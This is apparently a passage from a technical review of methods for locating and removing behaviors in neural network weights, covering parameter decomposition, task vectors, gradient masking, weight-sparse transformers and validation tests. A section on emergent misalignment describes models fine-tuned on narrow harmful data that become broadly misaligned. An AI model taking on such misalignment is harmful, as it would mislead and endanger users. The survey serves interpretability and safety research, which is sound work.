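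They then tried to swap the two completions, a stricter test because the decomposition isn't trained for it. In block 9, they chose one pair of components in the attention value matrix and another pair in the MLP output matrix. Within each pair, they exchanged the write directions, kept the read directions, and rescaled the results to account for the different sizes of the readings. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", even in the middle of natural code.

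The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most other tokens, including places where the model predicted "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried the swap only on these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best result from many attempts. The result is strong evidence that the read directions detect the library and the write directions determine its abbreviation. However, as they acknowledge, short memorized sequences are an easy target, and removing knowledge about the world will probably be harder.

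### Tying components to activation features

Targeted decomposition still evaluates components mainly by their effect on the model's final output, which in a deep model may be many layers away from the matrix under study. Cao and colleagues instead compare the components with the matrix's own output and tie each component to a feature in the activations. They call this activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

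Ideally, each component would affect or respond to only a few features. Checking this directly would mean testing every feature with every component, and with 36,864 of each, that is about 1.4 billion pairs at every training step. ASPD avoids this by using one sparse code both to describe the activations and to switch the components on and off.

An encoder reads the residual stream r and produces a code z with about 32 active entries per token. Entry k gives the amount of feature k, and component k is on whenever that entry is positive. Leaving out some auxiliary terms, training minimizes

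E‖Wx − Σ uₖ(vₖᵀx)‖² + E‖r − d(z)‖²

where the sum covers only the components that are on, and the decoder d rebuilds the residual stream from the code. The first term is the local reconstruction loss. The second is the usual loss of a sparse autoencoder.

Pairing each component with an autoencoder feature reduces the rotation indeterminacy. If a token activates feature 1 but not feature 2, component 1 has to work without component 2, so an analyst can't freely mix the two. However, the components then depend on the particular autoencoder, including how it splits features and how its features differ between training runs.

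The result also depends on which activations the encoder takes as input. When Cao and colleagues used activations from inside a layer, most components were almost never active, so they chose the residual stream. They assume that if W doesn't use a feature, the matching component will be small. In their decomposition of GPT-2 Small, the query, key and value matrices of each layer share one code. Component 341 responds to names in both the key and value matrices of one layer only because the method forces it to be active on the same tokens in both.

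The local loss also has a drawback, because it rewards components for reproducing all of W's output, even the parts that later layers don't use. Bushnaq and colleagues call these parts "superposition noise" and don't normally train VPD to reproduce them. The practical difference may be modest, since VPD's error on the hidden activations was 0.41, compared with 0.33 when they trained on those activations directly.

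A bigger concern for deletion is that ASPD doesn't require the components to add up to W or to survive arbitrary ablations. The false decomposition of the identity matrix from the previous section would therefore have zero local loss if only one feature is active at a time and the code turns on only that feature's component, dₖdₖᵀ. But the analyst's encoder, not the network, selects the component, so deleting d₁d₁ᵀ from the weights would still disturb the other four features.

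Cao and colleagues tested both requirements on a related method that takes its read directions from a transcoder's encoder. Adding the requirements generally made the results worse. They still think the ablation requirement could make components easier to edit, if someone finds a way to train with it successfully.

### The comparison with VPD

To compare the methods, Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 Small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma 2 2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen3-8B. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the output of each matrix and chose target features from it. For each target, they deleted between 1 and 50 of the components they estimated would affect it most.

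Their localization score is the change in the target feature divided by the total change in all features. They also divided this score by the score for deleting the same number of random components from the same decomposition. The table gives the score for single targets, with this ratio in brackets.

| Model | ASPD | Transcoder method | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.040 (3.1) | 0.049 (3.0) | 0.017 (0.9) |
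| Gemma 2 2B | 0.013 (2.7) | 0.012 (4.3) | 0.004 (0.5) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.053 (6.7) | 0.050 (2.5) | 0.020 (0.9) |

On Qwen, ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as localized as random ones, while VPD's were slightly worse than random. These ratios exaggerate the gap because each method has its own random baseline. Dividing the localization scores by the ratios suggests that random edits scored about 0.008 with ASPD and 0.022 with VPD. The transcoder method had almost the same localization score as ASPD but a much lower ratio. ASPD's localization score was two to three times VPD's, but about 95% of the change from ASPD's edits on Qwen still fell on features they weren't supposed to touch.

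The score also leaves out important side effects, because Cao and colleagues measured it only on tokens where a target feature was active, while a deleted component is missing on every token. They didn't measure how these edits changed the model's predictions. The score depends, too, on how the separate autoencoder divides up the matrix's output. ASPD learns to reproduce that same output, whereas VPD's training is based on the model's final predictions, so the test probably favors ASPD.

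VPD may not have performed at its best either. Bushnaq and colleagues decompose all of a model's matrices together and adjust the loss weights by hand. Cao and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, trained VPD on single matrices and used the same VPD loss weights for all three models. One matrix in a deep network may affect the final output so little that most of its components look unnecessary. That supports Cao and colleagues' case for a local loss, but it also makes training on single matrices an unusually hard setting for VPD.

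They did try to improve VPD's results by adding the local loss, adjusting the sparsity automatically and ignoring tokens where a component had low causal importance. In one test, a language model was given four examples that activated a component and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out, so guessing would score 0.20. Ignoring tokens with importance below 0.1 raised VPD's score from 0.37 to 0.53 on GPT-2, but only from 0.20 to 0.22 on Gemma and from 0.22 to 0.26 on Qwen. ASPD scored 0.62 on Gemma and 0.57 on Qwen. This is fairly good evidence that VPD doesn't transfer easily to single matrices of larger models, but much weaker evidence that a full decomposition would fail if people who know the method well tuned it.

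Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small and studied the Mary-and-John task. At the second "John", one attention head attends to the word that followed the first "John". When they deleted a query component that responds to names and a key component that responds to words following names, this attention pattern disappeared. But they found no component specifically for the word after "John", so the deletion would presumably also affect how the head handles other names.

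## Using the training process to locate a behavior

The methods so far start from a finished network. An editor who also has the weights from before a training run, or can train the model again, has evidence that the finished weights don't contain.

### Task vectors and negation

In 2022 Ilharco and colleagues introduced the task vector, which is the weight difference from fine-tuning on one task. If θ₀ stands for all the weights of the starting model and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀. Adding several task vectors to θ₀ gives the model several skills, and subtracting one makes it worse at that task. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, write the subtraction, or negation, as

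θ₀ − λτ

where the editor chooses the strength λ.

Negation subtracts τ from θ₀, whereas undoing the fine-tuning subtracts it from θ₁, which returns the model to θ₀. Suppose an image classifier learned to recognize car models in its original training, and someone tries to remove that ability by fine-tuning a copy on cars and subtracting the resulting weight change, scaled by λ, from the original. If fine-tuning added a component u vᵀ that the original didn't contain, the subtraction adds a new component, −λu vᵀ, that pushes the output away from the right answer. All the weights the original model used to recognize cars are still there. A successful negation therefore shows that subtracting τ suppresses the behavior, but not that τ is the unit behind it.

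Subtracting the weight difference produced by a training run can undo what the run taught, but it usually removes other things too. Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, subtracted the difference vectors of three models fine-tuned for medicine. Average accuracy on medical tests fell from 72.4% to 25.3% in a Llama model, from 80.2% to 74.4% in a Qwen model and from 79.3% to 78.9% in a Phi model. On one four-option test, the Llama model scored 9.4%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to answer in the required form. The Phi model, which had started from a version that could already follow instructions, lost almost no accuracy, so much of the Llama model's "medical" difference was probably instruction following.

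The form in which the weight difference is stored doesn't help to divide it into units. The two factors of a LoRA update BA are as arbitrary as those of any other matrix product, and they partly reflect the random values that one of them had at the start of training.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, looked for structure in full fine-tuning instead. They trained all the weights of Llama 3 8B on commonsense questions and compared the matrices before and after. The largest singular values grew and the leading singular vectors became nearly perpendicular to the original ones, while the rest hardly changed. They conclude that new knowledge goes into a few leading directions. But they compared each vector with the original vector of the same rank, so two directions that swapped ranks would also have looked perpendicular. Even if they are right,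 this only locates everything the run taught together, in one small block of directions.

### What several fine-tunes add

More training runs can divide the difference. Suppose fine-tuning can teach a model to flatter and to rhyme, and the weight changes for these are F and R. A single run that teaches both gives F + R, which an editor can split in any number of ways. Now suppose there are two runs with different mixtures:

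D₁ = 2F + R and D₂ = F + 2R

If the editor knows the strengths, F = (2D₁ − D₂)/3 and R = (2D₂ − D₁)/3. This works for matrices of any rank.

If the strengths are unknown, the ranks can still give the answer. Let F and R be the two planted units from the two-by-two example, so that

D₁ = [[2, 0], [0.6, 0.8]] and D₂ = [[1, 0], [1.2, 1.6]]

For most values of t, the matrix D₁ − tD₂ has rank two. It has rank one only when its determinant, (2 − t)(0.8 − 1.6t), is zero, which happens at t = 2 and t = 0.5. At t = 2 the matrix is −3R, and at t = 0.5 it is 1.5F. The editor can then work out how much of F and how much of R is in D₁. The uniqueness result for three-way arrays applies here too, with the training runs as the third dimension. If F had rank five, the runs could separate it from R but could not determine its five components.

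The equations can't separate the two behaviors if both runs contain them in the same proportion, because D₂ is then just a multiple of D₁. If the proportions are nearly equal, the equations greatly amplify any error in the differences. For example, if each run's difference contains an independent random error of size e, the mixtures above give F with an error of about 0.75e. With D₁ = 1.1F + R and D₂ = F + 1.1R, the error is about 7e.

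Every run may also make a common change C, such as learning the format of the training examples. The formula for F then gives F + C/3, and the editor needs a third run that teaches the format but neither behavior to remove C. The changes also may not be additive. Training on both kinds of example might produce a shared mechanism that neither kind would produce alone, and no combination of single-behavior runs would contain it. For a large collection of fine-tunes with uncontrolled mixtures, separating the changes becomes the problem that ICA is meant to solve.

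A simple way to remove C is to subtract one run from another that taught the opposite. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues take the difference between models trained on contrasting writing styles and add it to a base model, using a multiplier to set the strength of the style. In the example, D₁ − D₂ = F − R, which cancels any C but leaves −R, so subtracting the result from a model removes flattery and adds rhyme. For styles this is harmless, since someone who wants less formality presumably wants more informality. An editor who wants to delete only one of the two behaviors also needs a neutral run.

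### Weight disentanglement

Task arithmetic works well when each task vector affects only its own task. In 2023 Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues called this property weight disentanglement. As Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) define it in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, a model f has the property if, for every choice of strengths αₜ,

f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀ + αᵢτᵢ) when x belongs to task i

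f(x; θ₀ + Σ αₜτₜ) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

To measure how far two tasks are from this ideal, one can add the second task's vector and see how much the outputs on the first task's data change:

drift = average of ‖f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) − f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁)‖² over task 1's inputs

*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to last-layer activations. For someone removing task 2, task 1's inputs are the retained data and the drift is the side effect.

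Both groups simplify the problem by treating the model as linear near θ₀. Adding τ₂ to the weights then changes the output by J(x)τ₂, where J(x) contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Disentanglement therefore requires J(x)τ₂ = 0 on task 1's data.

Liu and colleagues prove that this holds if the two tasks use separate columns of the weight matrices. They also argue that this separation makes the columns of different tasks perpendicular, and they find that the columns in a CLIP image model are close to perpendicular. This is weak evidence, because random vectors with 768 entries, the width of that model, typically meet within about two degrees of a right angle. Liu and colleagues accept that real tasks usually share features, so their method, OrthoReg, adds a penalty during fine-tuning that pushes the columns of each weight difference to be perpendicular. They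 report consistent gains for several kinds of task arithmetic. This penalty doesn't make a weight difference easier to split, however. If the perpendicular columns also have equal lengths, all the singular values are equal and the SVD has no unique set of directions.

Porrello and colleagues penalize the drift itself. In the linear approximation it equals

α₂² τ₂ᵀGτ₂, where G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over task 1's inputs

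Whoever holds task 1's data can calculate G once and share it in place of the data. For a single 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix, though, G has a trillion entries. The researchers approximate it with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, A for the layer's inputs and B for how strongly the final output responds to the layer's output. Merullo and colleagues built their curvature basis from very similar averages, but they used them to choose what to delete from a finished model. Here they shape the weight difference while it forms. For a rank-one change u vᵀ, the approximate penalty is

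(uᵀBu)(vᵀAv)

So training can avoid it with either a read direction that the other task's inputs don't use or a write direction that doesn't affect later layers. The method also merges the matrices of all other tasks into one pair per layer, so its resource requirements don't grow as tasks are added. Porrello and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for addition and negation, and find that performance depends little on the strengths αₜ.

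Neither method recovers units that were already there. Many different weight changes can teach a model to recognize cars, and the penalty selects one that doesn't affect the other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning might have produced one that does. Disentanglement also applies to the whole vector τ₂ and doesn't constrain how to divide it, so at most it supports treating τ₂ as a block. The penalty protects only tasks that contributed to G, a limit it shares with the curvature edit that damaged arithmetic.

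Some evidence suggests that pretrained models have this modularity without a penalty. In his thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, Favero (2025) reports that distinct directions in the weight space of large pretrained models affect distinct, task-specific regions of what the model computes. He also argues that linear fine-tuning isn't what makes task arithmetic work. If so, the proofs above explain a simplified version of the phenomenon.

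### Do different models learn the same change?

If a task corresponded to one real change, different models trained on it should agree in some way. Park and Cho compare the effects of fine-tuning rather than the weights, which can't be compared directly when models differ in size or architecture. For models that match images with text, they use a fixed set of images and prompts and record how fine-tuning changes the similarity between each image and each prompt. The resulting table has the same shape for every model.

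The comparison covered six models and eight tasks. Tables for the same task in different models had an average cosine of 0.47, while tables for different tasks in the same model averaged 0.23. So the task affects the table more than the model does, but a cosine of 0.47 implies that the part specific to each model is about as large as the part they share. Tables for two satellite-image tasks in the same model had a cosine of 0.57, which is higher than the average for the same task in different models.

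Park and Cho then used one model's table to edit another model. They solved for a matrix M that would produce the desired changes when they multiplied the target's last layer by I + αM. Negating a task this way lowered accuracy on it by 35.2 points and accuracy on a general image test by 4.5 points. This is a useful reduction, and it required no access to the target's own fine-tuning. But the edit changes only the last layer, so whatever the earlier layers compute about the task is still there. The table also constrains M only along the directions that the prompts use, and a preference for small matrices determines the rest. The models share an effect on behavior, which each can implement with different weights.

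### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. This is a good test for methods that locate behavior, because the person editing the model knows which training run caused the problem and has the difference between the weights before and after that run.

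*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three LoRA fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on different harmful data. For each fine-tune, the researchers estimated a direction in the residual stream that separates misaligned from aligned answers. They then put the outputs of individual fine-tuned attention heads into the original model to see which heads contributed to that direction. Three head locations recurred across the fine-tunes, but when the researchers exchanged activations at those locations between fine-tunes, the activations only partly substituted for one another. A shared location is therefore a good place to look for a shared unit, but it doesn't show that the fine-tunes learned the same one.

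*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a stronger causal result. The researchers found a subspace of activations linked to misalignment and projected it out of the residual stream on every forward pass during fine-tuning. Broad misalignment never appeared, and the average alignment score was 92.4, compared with 34.0 without the projection. These scores come from a version of the test that first removed the subspace's considerable overlap with the model's general assistant direction. Adding the subspace's activity to an untouched model produced broad misalignment, which increased with the amount added.

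Applying the same projection to the weight gradients changed nothing. A likely reason is that the original weights already write to this subspace, and fine-tuning only has to change what triggers them. If so, the weight difference doesn't contain the whole behavior. The result therefore supports a causal direction in the activations but doesn't identify which weights to delete. The researchers also note that the projection improved alignment uniformly, which would happen if it removed a shared route, but also if it raised alignment in general.

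Emergent misalignment may be less stable than these results suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Misaligned models had seemed to recover almost at once after a few good examples, but this recovery depended largely on the lengths of the responses. A direction extracted by contrasting two sets of answers could also pick up differences such as length.

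*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that stopping training early usually avoids the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. This might help locate the misalignment, since early and late checkpoints would contain the task changes and the misalignment changes in different proportions. If the task changes only grew in strength between the two checkpoints, subtracting a scaled copy of the early checkpoint's weight changes from the late checkpoint's would leave the misalignment. Training probably alters the task changes in other ways too, so an editor would have to test whether this works.

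### Assigning a behavior a place in advance

An editor who controls training from the start can decide which part of the network learns a behavior. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced a general way to do this. The model processes every example as usual, but when training works backward to calculate the weight updates, a mask blocks the gradient along chosen paths. The mask depends on the example, so the editor can decide which data changes which parts of the network.

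Their first demonstration was a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuilds them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16. Afterward, a decoder given only the second 16 numbers could rebuild 5 to 9 but produced nearly the same blur for each digit from 0 to 4. Ordinary training would not have produced this division. A network trained on only one of the two sets can rebuild the other quite well, so ordinary training produces features that all digits share.

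Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million parameters in which the token "California" could update only the weights that write to the first coordinate of the residual stream, in layers 6 to 18. That coordinate, which would normally have had no particular meaning, ended up aligned most closely with "California", followed by "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had never routed. Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related data absorption. Absorption helps when an editor can't label every example of an unwanted behavior, but it also makes the boundary of the behavior hard to control. Deleting this coordinate to remove California would probably affect Oregon too.

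One way to remove a behavior is to add extra neurons to a model, route the unwanted data to them during training, delete them, and then repair the damage by training briefly on retained data. This was tested in small models trained on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the target. When only some of the target stories were labeled, the method removed the target better than every alternative tested, including data filtering, which means training from scratch without the labeled stories.

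Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the target and treat three kinds of training text differently:

- On text labeled as the target, the whole model runs, but only the reserved weights learn.
- On text that is clearly about something else, they set the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
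- On all other text, training proceeds as normal.

After training, the new method permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which disturbed learning elsewhere and still let the target data change some weights outside the reserved part. The new method calculates every gradient and then discards the updates to those outside weights.

The unlabeled text could spread the target throughout the model. To measure this leakage, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target, and left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, although its training had included 144 million unlabeled ones. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.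 Once the reserved weights begin to specialize, unlabeled Spanish text also mostly updates those weights.

The more realistic test removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, the researchers reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons. The table expresses performance as the share of an ordinary model's training needed to match it. Weak filtering drops only biology articles, while strict filtering also drops articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

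| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filtering | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filtering | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removes the most biology and keeps more of the related subjects than strict filtering does, but it lowers general knowledge by about 5%. Filtering scores above 100% on general knowledge because it replaces the dropped articles with more general text.

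The deletion accounts for little of the missing biology ability in these results. Before it, the model was already only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of training, because the reserved part was too small, or too isolated, to learn the subject well. A looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per layer and fewer blocked updates, is more convincing. Before deletion, its performance on other subjects was close to an ordinary model's. Its biology fell from 70% by the same measure to 12% after deletion, so the deleted weights had carried most of the ability.

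The removal also held up fairly well under retraining. Restoring biology took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a standard unlearning method. However, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) found that, in general, a behavior can return while an edit stays in place.

Gradient masking avoids the identifiability problem because the editor reserves a block of weights for the behavior before training, so nobody has to interpret the block's individual components. But the editor has to name the behavior in advance and can't apply the method to a model that is already trained. The method also doesn't separate what is inside the block. If the block holds both virology and botany, and the editor later wants to remove only virology, its weights are as ambiguous as any others.

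### Weight-sparse transformers

Training can also encourage a model to form separate parts without targeting a particular behavior. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing almost all weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models.

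Limiting the number of nonzero weights restricts the rotation indeterminacy, much as Thurstone's search for zeros did in factor analysis. Rotating a matrix with few nonzero entries usually produces one with many, which would exceed the limit. The neurons and the residual coordinates therefore both become privileged bases.

For 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and single attention channels, that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. At the same performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark. In it, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string.

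Deleting a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on the circuit's task, so the task needs those nodes. Other tasks may need them too. The four main parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Deleting all four parts would also cut the other 32. Deleting only the 9 might be safer, and a sparse model at least makes it possible to list them.

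A small circuit may also misrepresent what the full model does. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) applied a similar search to a nonsense task: continuing with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to have learned this rule. This is a fault in the search, not necessarily in sparse training, but someone who relied on the circuit to edit the model could delete the wrong nodes.

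Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They delete one weight, find the places in a body of text where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule that describes those places. One rule was simply that the current word is "import" or "from". To test a rule, they put the weight back only where the rule applies and measure how much of the lost performance returns:

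recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored by the rule − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

A good rule must apply to at most half of the text and recover at least 75% of the damage, and its opposite must recover no more than 25%.

In their summary, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of a sparse model's weights have a single short description. Their strictest test, which repeats the measurement on ten new samples of text, gives 15.0% of nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model and 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The percentages depend on the test and on which language model writes the descriptions, but they were higher for sparse models in every variant.

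These descriptions can be more specific than a description of a whole neuron. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responded to numbers, and its nine input weights had separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. For removal, such a rule is more useful than a label on an activation because it predicts where deleting the weight will do damage. The rule doesn't explain what the weight computes in those places, and the test allows up to a quarter of the damage to fall outside the rule. Most nonzero weights have no such rule, though some may have roles that a short test on nearby words can't express.

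Training sparse models takes far more computation than gradient masking. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on ending a line of code with a colon, worked less well. Both changes acted on the ordinary model's activations, so anyone who wanted to edit its weights would still have to find the ones responsible.

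## How to test whether the recovered units are real

An editor with a list of components can run four tests before deleting any of them:

| Test | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method recover units that someone planted in a network? | The method works when its assumptions hold | The method or its training is unreliable even where the answer is known |
| Do different seeds and methods give the same components? | The result doesn't depend on the random start or on one method's assumptions | The components are ambiguous, the training was poor, or the runs divided one block differently |
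| Do the components predict the effects of combinations not used to fit them? | The decomposition covers edits beyond those already tried | The components interact in ways the decomposition leaves out |
| Does removing a component change the behavior it responds to, and no other? | The component's label is a fair guide to the edit | Later layers ignore the component, something replaces it, or its effects are broader than its label |

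### Planted units and empty networks

A test with planted units is easy to pass if the units fit the method's assumptions, as perpendicular units of different strengths do for the SVD. A useful test therefore includes units that violate those assumptions.

Planting units by training is more realistic than planting them by hand, but it requires checking that the network learned separate units. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a check on small transformers trained to either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components in six models. The circuit-finding method then detected this difference. This lends credibility to its finding of no functional difference in the main experiment, where only the frequency of the copied tokens varied.

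The opposite check is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights, which contain no learned units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this check and takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to social situations in a dead fish. In one test, simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a language model, with accuracy well above chance. But they didn't do significantly better at any layer than they did on 100 randomized copies. If decomposing a random network gives components that are just as sparse and easy to label as those from the trained network, those qualities aren't evidence of learned units.

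### Agreement and how to compare blocks

The SVD gives the same answer on every run, yet both of its components in the two-by-two example are mixtures. Two methods can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption, so their agreement is stronger evidence when their assumptions differ.

Disagreement between runs can be harmless, because two runs can find the same block and split it differently. For example, if one run splits the 2×2 identity matrix along the coordinate axes and another splits it along the diagonals, each component has a cosine of only 0.5 with its best match in the other run. For a 50×50 identity matrix split along two sets of axes that differ by a random rotation, the average best cosine is about 0.13. The figure of 0.28 between VPD runs is therefore hard to interpret by itself.

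One way to compare blocks A and B is to add up the components in each and compare the sums:

difference = ‖S_A − S_B‖ / ‖S_A‖, where S_A = Σ uₖvₖᵀ over the components in A

The other way is to compare the spaces spanned by their write directions. Let the columns of Q_A be perpendicular unit vectors that span one space, and let the columns of Q_B do the same for the other. The singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are the cosines of the angles between the two spaces, and they all equal 1 if the spaces are the same. The read directions need the same comparison.

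Whether to compare two blocks by their sums or their spans depends on the edit. Deleting a block subtracts its sum from W, so blocks with equal sums give the same edit. Blocks with equal spans can give different edits. For example, the identity matrix and a 90-degree rotation both read from and write to the whole plane, but their cosine similarity as matrices is zero. Comparing spans is enough if the edit removes everything that W reads from a space, because that edit doesn't depend on the block's sum or how the block is divided.

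Blocks can agree just because they are large. If each block contains every component, both blocks sum to W. Two random spaces that each fill half the dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.5. An editor should compare the score with that of random blocks of the same size, and look for the smallest blocks that still agree. Another check is to change the data, as Vigouroux and Sharkey did when they compared a joint decomposition of two prompts with separate decompositions of each.

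### Predicting combinations

In any factorization, right or wrong, removing several components from one matrix changes the matrix's output by the sum of their separate contributions. A test of how components combine therefore has to measure the model's final output, after later layers have processed the change. The swap of "np" and "pd" was a test of this kind.

Removing units one at a time can be a poor guide to the effect of removing them together. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied three connections in GPT-2 that help with the Mary-and-John task. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is strange because the three connections form a single path through one attention head, and cutting a path twice should do little more than cutting it once. The result needs replication, but someone editing the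 model after testing only single removals would have had no warning of the drop in accuracy.

Two components can be real even if their effects don't add up, since either may be enough to produce the behavior on its own. A decomposition that describes them as alternatives correctly predicts this result.

Additive effects also don't prove that the components carry the behavior. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports an experiment on 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. The effects of all 4,096 subsets were almost perfectly additive, and the group had a similar effect on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal rather than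 information about a particular city, so deleting them to remove one fact would weaken the others too.

### Features that look separate

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether features that look separate can also be changed separately. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 sentences with known labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how strongly two labels, such as science and positive sentiment, were correlated.

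They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The first was a standard design. Top-K kept only the largest entries, and SpADE made weaker assumptions about the geometry of concepts. The fourth, a shift autoencoder, was trained on the differences between the activations of two sentences. They compared these with raw neurons, an untrained autoencoder, public autoencoders trained on ordinary text, and linear classifiers trained on the labels.

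One study measured how well each concept correlated with its best feature. Linear classifiers did best until the correlation between the science and positive-sentiment labels reached about 0.9. Among the methods trained without labels, the shift and Top-K autoencoders did best, and the shift autoencoder's scores held up even when the two labels always occurred together.

More detailed scores showed that the autoencoders' features contained nearly all the information about the concepts, and that most features predicted only one concept. But each concept was spread over several features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to approach its best accuracy. The autoencoders had therefore recovered the concepts up to a linear mixture, but not as single features.

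Mueller and colleagues then set the best feature for each concept to five times its highest normal value. Classifiers at the model's last layer measured how much every concept changed:

selectivity = change in the target / total change in the values of other concepts

They expected high selectivity because most features had predicted only one concept, but the average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the three kinds of autoencoder with reported scores. The changes in unrelated concepts therefore added up to more than the change in the target. That total covers seven to nine values, so a score of 0.25 means that a typical unrelated value changed about half as much as the target, while 0.84 means about 15% as much. Some individual concepts scored much higher, up to 1.29.

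More strongly correlated training data didn't consistently make selectivity worse. Choosing features by their effect on the final classifiers, instead of by their correlation with the labels, produced larger changes but slightly lower selectivity. So neither the correlations in the training data nor how the features were chosen seems to explain the side effects.

Changing two features at once had almost exactly the same effect as adding the separate changes, with an R² of 0.98 or higher. The features didn't interact, but they weren't selective. For example, suppose one feature raises science by 2 and positive sentiment by 1, while another raises them by 0.5 and 2. Together they raise science by 2.5 and positive sentiment by 3. The effects are perfectly additive even though each feature affects both concepts.

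The shift autoencoder's effects had to add up, because it worked on the same last layer as the linear classifiers that measured the changes. The other autoencoders changed a middle layer, so their results are more informative.

Raising a feature to five times its maximum is much more drastic than deleting it, so the experiment may exaggerate the side effects of a deletion. The experiment also concerns activations, not weight components. Still, it is good evidence that a feature can respond to one concept but affect several when it is changed.

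### How many explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues got the earlier counts by finding a sub-network and then interpreting it as logic gates. They also searched in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate values. To test a match, they ran the network on one input but gave the chosen neurons the activations they had on another. They made the corresponding change to the algorithm and checked whether the two outputs agreed. A match was perfect if the outputs agreed for every pair of inputs.

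Researchers tested two algorithms against the network that computed XOR. Both matched it perfectly, with a total of 159 different mappings. When the researchers widened the hidden layers of such networks from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and the search that started with sub-networks never found exactly one explanation for a network.

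A search of the last layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones found 3,209 valid sub-networks. The whole network was larger, but those layers had at most three neurons each, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

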